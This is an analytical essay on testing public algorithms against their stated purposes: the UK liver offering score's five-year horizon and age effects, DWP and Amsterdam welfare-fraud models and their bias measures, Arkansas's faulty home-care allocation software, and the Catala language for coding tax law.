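According to the policy document, the scheme began in November 2013, when a working unit of the Liver Advisory Group, the committee responsible for liver allocation policy, started comparing ways of offering livers. It was asked to recommend the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit.

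*The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation that compared the existing system with three alternatives: giving livers to the patients in greatest need, to those who would live longest afterwards, or to those who would gain the most. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years, which was good evidence for that principle. But the simulation counted life-years only up to a limit, so it couldn't show what was lost by ignoring later years, and totals for the whole list don't show which patients lose their place.

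NHS Blood and Transplant also discussed the principles at annual meetings with patient groups, and the British Liver Trust, a charity, had a seat on the advisory group (British Liver Trust, *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live*, 2018). The clearest objection came from PSC Support, a charity that represents people with a bile duct disease. In its response, *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* (2015), Walmsley agreed that benefit was the best model in principle, but objected that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients gain, because a death at 30 loses more years than a death at 65. Walmsley added that long waits do particular damage to young people's careers and families.

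This was specification testing, done three years before the first offer. Unlike Ofqual's respondents, who had no finished model to examine, Walmsley had the proposed rule and correctly worked out what it implied. The cap stayed, and Narayanan and colleagues say it isn't clear why. They wonder whether the developers realised how large the age effect would be, since even the developers' 2024 paper on the score lists the cap as a limitation but does not mention that it moves younger patients down.

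### Results since 2018

In that paper, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that waiting-list mortality fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not suffer. The figures up to September 2025, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, are more mixed:

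| Died waiting, or left the list because their condition worsened | Before the scheme | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The ranges cover different yearly groups. The best groups since 2018 did much better than earlier groups, and the worst did about the same or slightly worse, although the pandemic disrupted part of the period. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any lives saved are due to a better measure of need, or simply to sharing livers nationally, which would have helped very ill patients in regions with few donors.

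The age mix of transplant recipients changed significantly, although the median age of people joining the list stayed almost the same. The Edinburgh researchers say that livers shifted from younger to older patients and that death rates on the waiting list became equal across ages. The equal death rates count in the scheme's favour. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to the website agediscrimination.info, so the score can't have caused the whole difference in waiting times.

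Doctors can offset some of the effect. Transplant centres choose who receives a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped, and these livers were used in 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the period. But they carry roughly twice the risk of failing, according to the policy document.

The monitoring would have had trouble detecting harm from the five-year horizon, because it follows patients for a year or two, while the years the score ignores start after the fifth. It did detect a software fault. In September 2019, an untested change was released with updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, and for eight days it affected how many patients appeared in the liver rankings.

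### Is five years defensible?

The developers, quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, explained that five years of follow-up were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not. Longer-term predictions are also less reliable, because anyone with 15 years of follow-up received a transplant 15 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different, and because a small error in a yearly death rate grows into a large one over decades.

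Some survival data beyond five years did exist. For adults awaiting a first liver, NHS Blood and Transplant (2015) reported that 68% were alive five years after joining the list and 57% after ten. One national percentage is far too little to fit a model with 22 inputs, but it would have supported a rough estimate of survival beyond year five. The five-year limit is also a rough estimate, because it values every later year at zero. By 2025, when the patient groups asked for years beyond the fifth to count for more, the scheme had also been collecting its own data for seven years.

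A longer horizon does not necessarily favour the youngest patients. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had transplants with patients who did not, over a period long enough for average survival to exceed 12 years. The gain was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. The youngest adults gained less than the middle groups partly because they survived longer without a transplant. The figures still don't support a two-to-one advantage for the over-60s.

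There is also an ethical case for a short horizon. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, but for a stable young patient the realistic alternative is often a transplant later. If the older patient gets today's liver and the younger one gets another in two years, both may live. This argument's weakness is that waiting can be terrible. A patient who had a transplant at 27 told PSC Support that, after a couple of years on the list, they were planning suicide. The charities want the scheme to take quality of life into account.

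Whether the five-year horizon departs from the scheme's purpose depends on which of the scheme's two aims matters more. A short horizon serves the aim of preventing deaths on the waiting list quite well, but it defeats the aim of maximising life-years whenever it gives a liver to someone who would gain fewer years. NHS Blood and Transplant announced both aims together and has not stated in its policy how many life-years it would give up to prevent one death.

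### Changing only the age

A metamorphic test would have exposed this. A tester would take one patient's record, keep the blood results, disease and donor the same, and calculate the score at ages 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65. The tester would then insert each version into a real waiting list and show liver specialists how far the patient moves. Because the test compares versions of the same patient, the specialists only have to say whether they accept the change in rank, preferably after writing down how large a change they would expect.

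They might accept some rise with age, since older people tend to be frailer, but they would want to know why if a patient moved from fortieth place to second. The tester could show them the two halves of the score separately. If most of the change is in predicted survival without a transplant, the tester could then compare those predictions with actual deaths at each age. Recalculating with horizons of ten and twenty years would show how much the five-year limit adds to the change. Running the same test with and without cancer would have exposed the other fault before launch.

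Narayanan and colleagues retell the Financial Times's account of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who more or less ran this test herself. She discovered by accident that a score would decide her place. NHS staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it, and she learned that doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-wrote the Lancet letter, and saw how much age mattered.

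Narayanan and colleagues dislike the obvious remedy of removing age from the inputs, because the horizon would still be five years and other inputs that vary with age could have some of the same effect. They suggest collecting better data, or requiring the ages of recipients to match a distribution that society considers fair. The latter would stop the drift towards older patients, but it can go wrong in the way a required grade distribution did, in any year when the patients most in need don't fit it.

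### Revisions and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the fitted models twice. In October 2022 it re-estimated them, a change that Narayanan and colleagues describe as correcting the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although that effect was statistically significant. Officials can therefore override an input's estimated effect, and they could do the same for age if they decided its effect was unacceptable.

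A formal review of the scheme followed. The British Liver Trust invited patients to contribute in March 2025 (*Your voice matters*, 2025). In April the seven patient groups asked for a review of the weight given to age and for independent experts to check the calculation, and said they wanted to know whether the cancer correction had worked. PSC Support advertised webinars on 23 September at which NHS Blood and Transplant would present draft recommendations (*NLOS*, 2025). Late that year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required. NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy, in effect from 3 October 2025, still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

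## Welfare fraud scoring in Amsterdam and at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's liver score predicts whether patients survive, which doctors can eventually observe. Fraud is harder to observe, because giving a benefits office wrong information is fraud only if the person meant to deceive, and a database doesn't record intent. It can show that someone left a savings account off a form, but a fraudster and a forgetful pensioner might both do that.

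Developers of fraud models need a proxy for fraud, and they usually take it from officials' decisions on earlier cases. Amsterdam's city government used whether an application was worth investigating, which includes honest mistakes. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is vaguer about its model, which scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. In a heavily redacted data protection assessment, DWP writes that it trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had judged to be fraudulent or not. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms, mentions only "historic Advances outcome data". According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, described the training data as past claims and fraud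 referrals, which are only suspicions. It described the claims the model flags as ones that could contain fraud and error, and errors may be innocent.

On any of these descriptions, the model learns to recognise people who resemble those officials have suspected before. If officials suspected the right people, that is close to recognising fraud. If they were too suspicious of some group, the model will probably flag too many of its members too.

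### DWP's model for advances

People who can't wait for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, which they repay later. By the end of 2019 DWP had identified 97,780 suspected frauds involving advances, worth an estimated £98 million to £147 million. It saw another spike in suspected fraud when the pandemic ended face-to-face checks. DWP introduced the model in 2021.

The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-scoring requests go to a DWP employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or knowing that the model selected them. DWP mixes in some low-scoring requests so that employees can't assume that every request they review is high-scoring. If the employee approves the request, the money typically arrives a day later than usual. Someone who is turned down can apply again, and the refusal does not determine the outcome of their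 Universal Credit claim.

DWP was slow to publish what it knew about the model's fairness. One annual report said only that the results of an analysis did not "present any immediate concerns", as the legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The National Audit Office reported some evidence of bias towards older claimants. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP then promised to publish its analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The charity also obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. This analysis found statistically significant disparities for every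 characteristic examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

In July 2025, DWP published a full assessment covering the year to March 2025. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which has the same title as the register entry, compares how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often employees then refused them. A value of 2 means that a group's requests were referred or refused twice as often as the comparison group's.

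| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
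| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The over-65s are a special case because they made up only 0.1% of the data and most people of that age can't get Universal Credit. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more troubling. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals ended in a refusal little more than half as often. The share of people whose requests were held up and then approved was therefore at least 2.8 times as high in the older group. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a suspicious request from a "60-year-old" may come from someone else. That could explain the high referral rate, but not why employees approved so many of the requests.

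DWP's standard is that the two ratios should be consistent, meaning that they move in the same direction. This standard is too easy to meet. DWP counts the result for couples as good because both ratios are below one. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and the share of referrals that ended in refusal was only a quarter as large for couples. If more than about a fifth of single people's referrals ended in refusal, the model wrongly referred couples more often than single people.

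DWP also counts every refusal as a correct referral. If employees are too quick to refuse foreign nationals, each unfair refusal makes the model look more accurate. Hiding the score stops employees from deferring to the model, but it can't remove a prejudice they share with the investigators whose decisions trained it. (Statisticians have a formal test of whether a model predicts the wrong thing, but it requires some better measure of the truth than this.)

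Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test in 2025, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP might have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it because of the results for age and nationality.

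### How much fraud the model finds

DWP says that requests flagged by the model are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a comparison sample. It says the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that DWP took the same fraction of each group. The sample can't be half low-risk and half high-risk, because flagged requests would then make up half of it and the ratio could hardly exceed two.

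Even so, the model probably misses most of the fraud. It referred over-65s at 49 times the rate of people aged 35 to 44, so it referred at most one in 49, or 2%, of the younger group. Applying the other ratios in the table shows that it referred at most about 4% of all requests. If the model refers 4% of requests and they contain fraud at about three times the average rate, it finds about 12% of the fraud.

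The financial results were modest too. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a letter in which DWP's permanent secretary said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests. He said DWP's other controls had prevented considerably more fraud. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

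DWP sent the promised follow-up, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), to the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026, and the committee published it in September. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model in August. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA was assured, on the basis of classified information from DWP, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model".

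In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were for different groups. A minister replied that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", but gave no figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The statement may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to an employee who decides on a payment. DWP has since confirmed that it is testing another model, which chooses Universal Credit claims for review. Researchers quoted in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* say that only 21% of such reviews find a payment error.

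Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't stop the model from flagging some nationalities more often, because other inputs can partly reveal nationality. Amsterdam left it out, and the first version of its model still wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, and its officials knew that such systems had failed badly elsewhere in the Netherlands. In a scandal over childcare benefits, the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

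The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated Smart Check and produced the fullest account of it. The Pulitzer Center carries the main article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the journalists the code and ran their tests on applicants' records, which privacy law prevented it from sharing. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, describes the method and results.

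In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations. It expected Smart Check, its scoring algorithm, to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

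Smart Check would replace the caseworker's first look at an application. It predicted whether the application was "investigation-worthy", using 15 inputs that included the applicant's assets, income, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose a type of model that people can inspect. Each applicant got a score between 0 and 1, and the city referred anyone above 0.56 to investigators.

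Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which officials had judged worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Caseworkers had also chosen whom to investigate, so the data contained few of the ordinary applications that the model would mostly score.

### Four ways to measure the bias

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

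| Share wrongly or rightly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who should not be investigated | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted every group to bear an equal share of that harm. DWP instead assesses its model by how often referrals are right, which is the reverse of the last measure. The results by that standard are almost equal for UK and non-UK nationals. The model would fail Amsterdam's standard, however, because the share of non-UK nationals it wrongly refers is at least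 2.27 times the share of UK nationals.

Lighthouse Reports says trade-offs between such measures are mathematically guaranteed if the groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation. For the measure the city chose, that claim is slightly too strong. A model could flag 34.6% of each group and wrongly flag 13.7% of each. This would make the first, second and fourth rows of the table equal, but not the third. The table also implies that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, so this model would miss many more of the non-Dutch cases.

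The first version also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the team could not correct the bias. It used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model is trained. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83, both groups contain the equivalent of 50 people who deserved investigation. Each remaining Western applicant counts as 0.83 and each remaining non-Western applicant as 1.25. Nationality then no longer predicts the "deserved investigation" label in the training data,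 so the model gains less from inputs that partly reveal nationality.

After Amsterdam retrained its model to correct for nationality, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the city's data. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men still did worse than women, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked the figures for parents.

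The Municipality of Amsterdam said in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process for almost all sensitive characteristics, and could select applications to investigate better than staff could.

### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, gave the people Smart Check would score a formal voice in the city's plans. Officials presented the project to the council in autumn 2021. They used fewer inputs and dropped age in response to its criticism, but after two more meetings the council refused to take part any further. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of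 applications were fraudulent.

Officials replied that the model would spare people needless investigations. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city wanted to check only the people who really needed it. This partly answers the council's argument, because caseworkers were already screening everyone to find that 3%. But the reply holds only if the model would flag fewer people, which nobody had yet shown on live applications.

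Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have accepted the idea. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told the reporters. He may have been right. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that, in a study of benefit recipients' attitudes, safeguards such as a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI. But the council's objections could still be valid. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had wanted to know whether the system would benefit her, which a test of average bias doesn't show.

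Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting. He wrote to officials that the model might be fair to migrants as a group but not to migrant women, and that if they corrected this, it might still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. There is less data on each smaller group, so a bias against it is harder to detect. The city went ahead, and told its elected council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

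### The pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register entry gives April to July. This time, flagged applicants could be investigated, but an employee first checked whether the flag was justified, and another made the final decision on the benefit.

The model met neither of the city's standards. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, a reversal of the first version's bias.

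The threshold probably explains many of the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applications do, which is roughly the share that caseworkers used to flag. If nothing else differs, the odds behind a score of 0.56 have to be adjusted:

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so the model would have sent investigators people with only that chance of needing investigation. To select only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have fixed this.

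### How the equality came apart

The investigation found no definite cause for the reversed bias, but a fairness condition that holds in one dataset can fail in another even if the model stays the same.

In this invented example, a model with no data on nationality wrongly flags 30% of people with several recent addresses, 15% of people with irregular incomes and 5% of everyone else. The other columns show how many of every 100 applicants are in each group.

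| Kind of applicant | Wrongly flagged | Dutch, old data | Non-Dutch, old data | Dutch, new data | Non-Dutch, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several recent addresses | 30% | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Irregular income | 15% | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Neither | 5% | 30 | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| **Wrongly flagged per 100** | | **13.5** | **13.5** | **16** | **11** |

In the old data, the model meets Amsterdam's condition exactly, but only because two differences cancel out. Non-Dutch applicants more often have several addresses, and Dutch applicants more often have irregular incomes. In the new data, the share of applicants with several addresses is ten percentage points higher among Dutch applicants and ten points lower among non-Dutch applicants. The same model wrongly flags Dutch applicants 45% more often.

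If $s_{gk}$ is the share of group $g$ that is of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is the rate at which the model wrongly flags that kind, the share of the group wrongly flagged is:

$$F_g = \sum_k s_{gk} f_k$$

Reweighting changes the model, and therefore the rates $f_k$, until $F_g$ is about the same for both groups. It doesn't control the shares $s_{gk}$, which depend on who applies. The equality is only safe if the two groups have the same mix of applicants or if every $f_k$ is the same. Even then, the rates can change, for instance if people with irregular incomes start filling in the form more accurately.

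Amsterdam's mid-2023 applicants applied at least a year after those in the test data. Chance may also explain some of the gap. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap is within the range chance would normally produce unless the model wrongly flagged more than about 300 people, a fifth of all applicants.

The city could have tested for this weakness before the pilot by giving some kinds of applicant more weight in the old data and recalculating the gap, to see how quickly the equality disappeared. It could also have run the reweighted model on applications from early 2023 and had experts check the flags without consequences for the applicants, as it had done with the first version.

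### Did the testing work?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning admitted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

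On one view, Amsterdam tested its model as it should have. The city set out what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people, found that it fell short and stopped within months. Robodebt's officials launched their system before anyone had properly evaluated the pilot, and it ran for years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, argues that any solution will take trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

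De Zwart thinks the city should never have given the task to a model, because nobody can legitimately judge what people will do from data about the past. He says the city used every tool the experts recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Bodaar reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons, and said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, "we're not going to do that anymore". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a test of whether responsible design can make such systems fair.

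The pilot supports the first view better than de Zwart allows. It revealed a failure that the city's earlier tests had missed, and the low threshold, at least, was an ordinary technical mistake. The pilot can't show that no model would work, nor does it resolve de Zwart's objection, because an accurate and unbiased Smart Check would still have predicted which applications officials consider suspicious. He suggests that the city look instead for residents who are entitled to welfare and never apply. The choice between these aims is a question about the city's purpose. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that such questions are for politics or ethics and can't be put "into a checkbox".

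In the pilot, Smart Check failed both its fairness condition and its purpose, so it was not strictly a case of divergence between the two. The danger was that the city might have treated the equality in its old data as proof of fairness and launched Smart Check without a pilot.

Supporters of the decision to stop seldom mention that the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often, as the model did in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet does not dispute the bias, and says the council had always told officials that the existing process was discriminatory. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

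## Checking benefit and tax software against the written rules

Amsterdam's officials could not look up whether an application deserved investigation. Many benefit and tax decisions are easier to check, because a law or regulation sets out how to calculate the amount, and anyone who knows the facts of a case can in principle work it out by hand. Agencies still run software that gets the amount wrong, and sometimes nobody notices until a court case.

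### Home care hours in Arkansas

ARChoices, an Arkansas Medicaid programme, pays for carers to help elderly and physically disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed. Its stated purpose is to keep people out of institutions such as nursing homes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) gave that decision to an algorithm.

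Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people who had lost hours, describes how the system worked. A nurse asked more than 280 questions, scoring many of the answers from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Software used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups". Each group had a fixed number of hours a week, which the nurse could not change.

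The Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) says the federal agency that oversees Medicaid approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. Officials also argued that leaving the decision to nurses invited favouritism, though people on the programme said the state had no evidence of any. In May 2016 a DHS review found that 47% of people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. DHS released no figures on the size of the cuts or of the increases that others received. The people who later sued in state court alleged that they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, a summary of one of the rulings.

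The errors in the software were discovered during an earlier federal case, which Legal Aid brought for two people on the programme, including 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked a witness, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan researcher who developed the groups, to work out from her assessment which group she belonged in. His answer differed from the software's. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and DHS agreed to restore her hours.

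The company that ran the software had installed a version of the algorithm that did not count problems caused by diabetes, and it had miscoded cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that the faults lowered the hours of hundreds of people, who had little chance of challenging the result without the lawsuit. The head of the responsible DHS division testified that he did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could explain it. According to De Liban, only nine of 196 people who appealed against their hours won, mostly on procedural grounds. An official who cannot redo the calculation is unlikely to find a coding error when hearing an appeal.

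Experts at a workshop covered in AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) thought that some of the harm in cases like this could have ended sooner if someone had tested the outputs at the start. Fries later told the state that leaving out diabetes had harmed about 19% of the people on the programme. If DHS had asked him to sort just 20 randomly chosen people by hand before the launch, the chance of missing the fault would have been $0.81^{20}$, or about 1.5%.

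### Cuts that correct code would also have made

Errors affected 19 per cent of the roughly 8,000 people on the programme, or about 1,500, and the cerebral palsy error affected hundreds more. DHS had cut the hours of about 4,000 people, so more than a third of the cuts, and probably about half, would have happened even if the software had no errors.

These cuts came from the groups and the hours DHS assigned to each. Suppose nurses would have given three people in the same group 30, 40 and 56 hours a week. If the state gives everyone in the group the average, 42 hours, it spends the same, but the person with the greatest need loses a quarter of their care. If it sets the figure low enough, more people lose hours. The algorithm sorts people into groups by need, but the state decides how many hours each group receives.

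DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind its hours, so nobody could check whether they suited the groups. The maximum rose from 56 hours a week to 81, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for 81, and in November only 158 people were in the group that received 46. Of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid of Arkansas for help in a year, most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. These cases are weak evidence about the whole programme, because people with large cuts are the most likely to look for a lawyer. They are consistent with the effect of fixed hours, which cut the most from the people in each group who need the most.

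The cuts may not have saved much money either. DHS put the average total cost of a person on ARChoices at $18,170, of which $8,504 was for the programme's own services, and the cost of a person in an institution at $50,100. Cutting those services by 43% saves about $3,700 per person. If one person in nine then had to move into a nursing home, the state would spend more than before. DHS could have estimated this before 2016, and it bears directly on the programme's stated purpose.

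Sources disagree about which problems came from faulty rules and which from faulty code. The company said the cerebral palsy error was its own, but it had believed it was using the right version for diabetes, which New York also used. Fries would not call that choice an error, although he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. The AI Now Institute report attributes the problems with both conditions to the underlying framework and counts the coding errors separately. The disagreement would be easy to settle if DHS had written down which version it wanted.

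The public had no adequate specification to read. In May 2018 a state court found that DHS's notice of the new rule had not explained the nature and significance of the change, and barred DHS from using the method until it had adopted the rule properly. The legislature also told the state to get rid of the system, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the people who sued. Because the courts acted on the lack of notice, the same rule might have survived if DHS had announced it properly.

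### Missouri published its draft

Missouri's Medicaid agency published a draft of its home care algorithm in 2018. Lawyers, care providers and the research group Upturn audited the draft before it took effect and projected that more than half of the people receiving care would lose it. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) reports that the state's final version removed far fewer, though KBIA (2024) reported that nearly 8,000 people could still lose care in its first year. Arkansas's algorithm set hours of care rather than eligibility, but the same kind of audit would have been possible there.

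Upturn also compared algorithms from Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC. *Calculated Need*, by Osman, Paul and Weil, examines these algorithms in detail. All five are supposed to apply the same federal requirement, but they gave significantly different results for the same person. Comparing several versions of one rule is a useful test when nobody knows the right answer, because versions that give different results can't all be correct.

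Osman and colleagues argue that debates about accuracy distract from the political decision to ration care, and they don't conclude that states need better algorithms. They found minutes of a meeting in which Nebraska's consultants offered to adjust the state's algorithm so that fewer people would qualify. They have a point about Arkansas, where the hours of care allotted mattered at least as much as the bugs. But their audit in Missouri seems to have kept thousands of people on the programme by making the political decision visible while the state could still change it.

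Nebraska has since had a dispute like the one in Arkansas. In 2025 the state introduced an assessment from interRAI, the research network that Fries heads. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 people lost funding and 717 more gained access to services. By the end of January, 238 families had appealed and none had won. *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* (Reyes, 2026) reports that a contractor was reviewing the tool by August 2026.

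### Writing the law and the code together

Statutes are awkward to program because they state the general rule first and give exceptions later, sometimes pages later, whereas programmers usually list the special cases first and leave everything else to a final line. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed to follow the statute's order. A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together and put the code for each paragraph next to it, so the lawyer can check the code against the text.

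Catala is based on default logic, which deals with conclusions that hold unless something gets in the way. A default has this form:

$$\frac{a \;:\; b_1, \dots, b_n}{c}$$

A default rule lets you conclude $c$ if $a$ is true and nothing known contradicts any of the assumptions $b_1$ to $b_n$. Unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can remove a conclusion if it contradicts one of the assumptions. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. If a person owned and lived in the home for two of the last five years ($a$), and there is no sign of another exempt sale in the last two years ($b$), that profit is exempt ($c$). Evidence of another exempt sale in those two years cancels the exemption.

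The exemption also has a cap. In simplified Catala, with a summary of each paragraph in place of the legal text, part of the rule looks like this:

```
(b)(1): exempt at most $250,000.

  definition gain_cap equals $250,000

(b)(2)(A): $500,000 for couples who meet joint conditions.

  exception definition gain_cap
    under condition joint_conditions_met
    consequence equals $500,000

(b)(4): $500,000 for some surviving spouses.

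  exception definition gain_cap
    under condition sold_within_two_years_of_death
      and joint_conditions_met_before_death
    consequence equals $500,000
```

Here is what the section implies for people who make a profit of $400,000 and meet the other requirements:

| Seller | Cap | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single person | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple filing jointly, both lived there | $500,000 | $0 |
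| Widow who sells 23 months after the death | $500,000 | $0 |
| Widow who sells 25 months after the death | $250,000 | $150,000 |

A programmer who began by asking whether the seller is married would probably treat both widows as single, and the first would pay tax she doesn't owe on $150,000. In Catala, the exception for widows stays attached to the paragraph that creates it, so it is harder to overlook.

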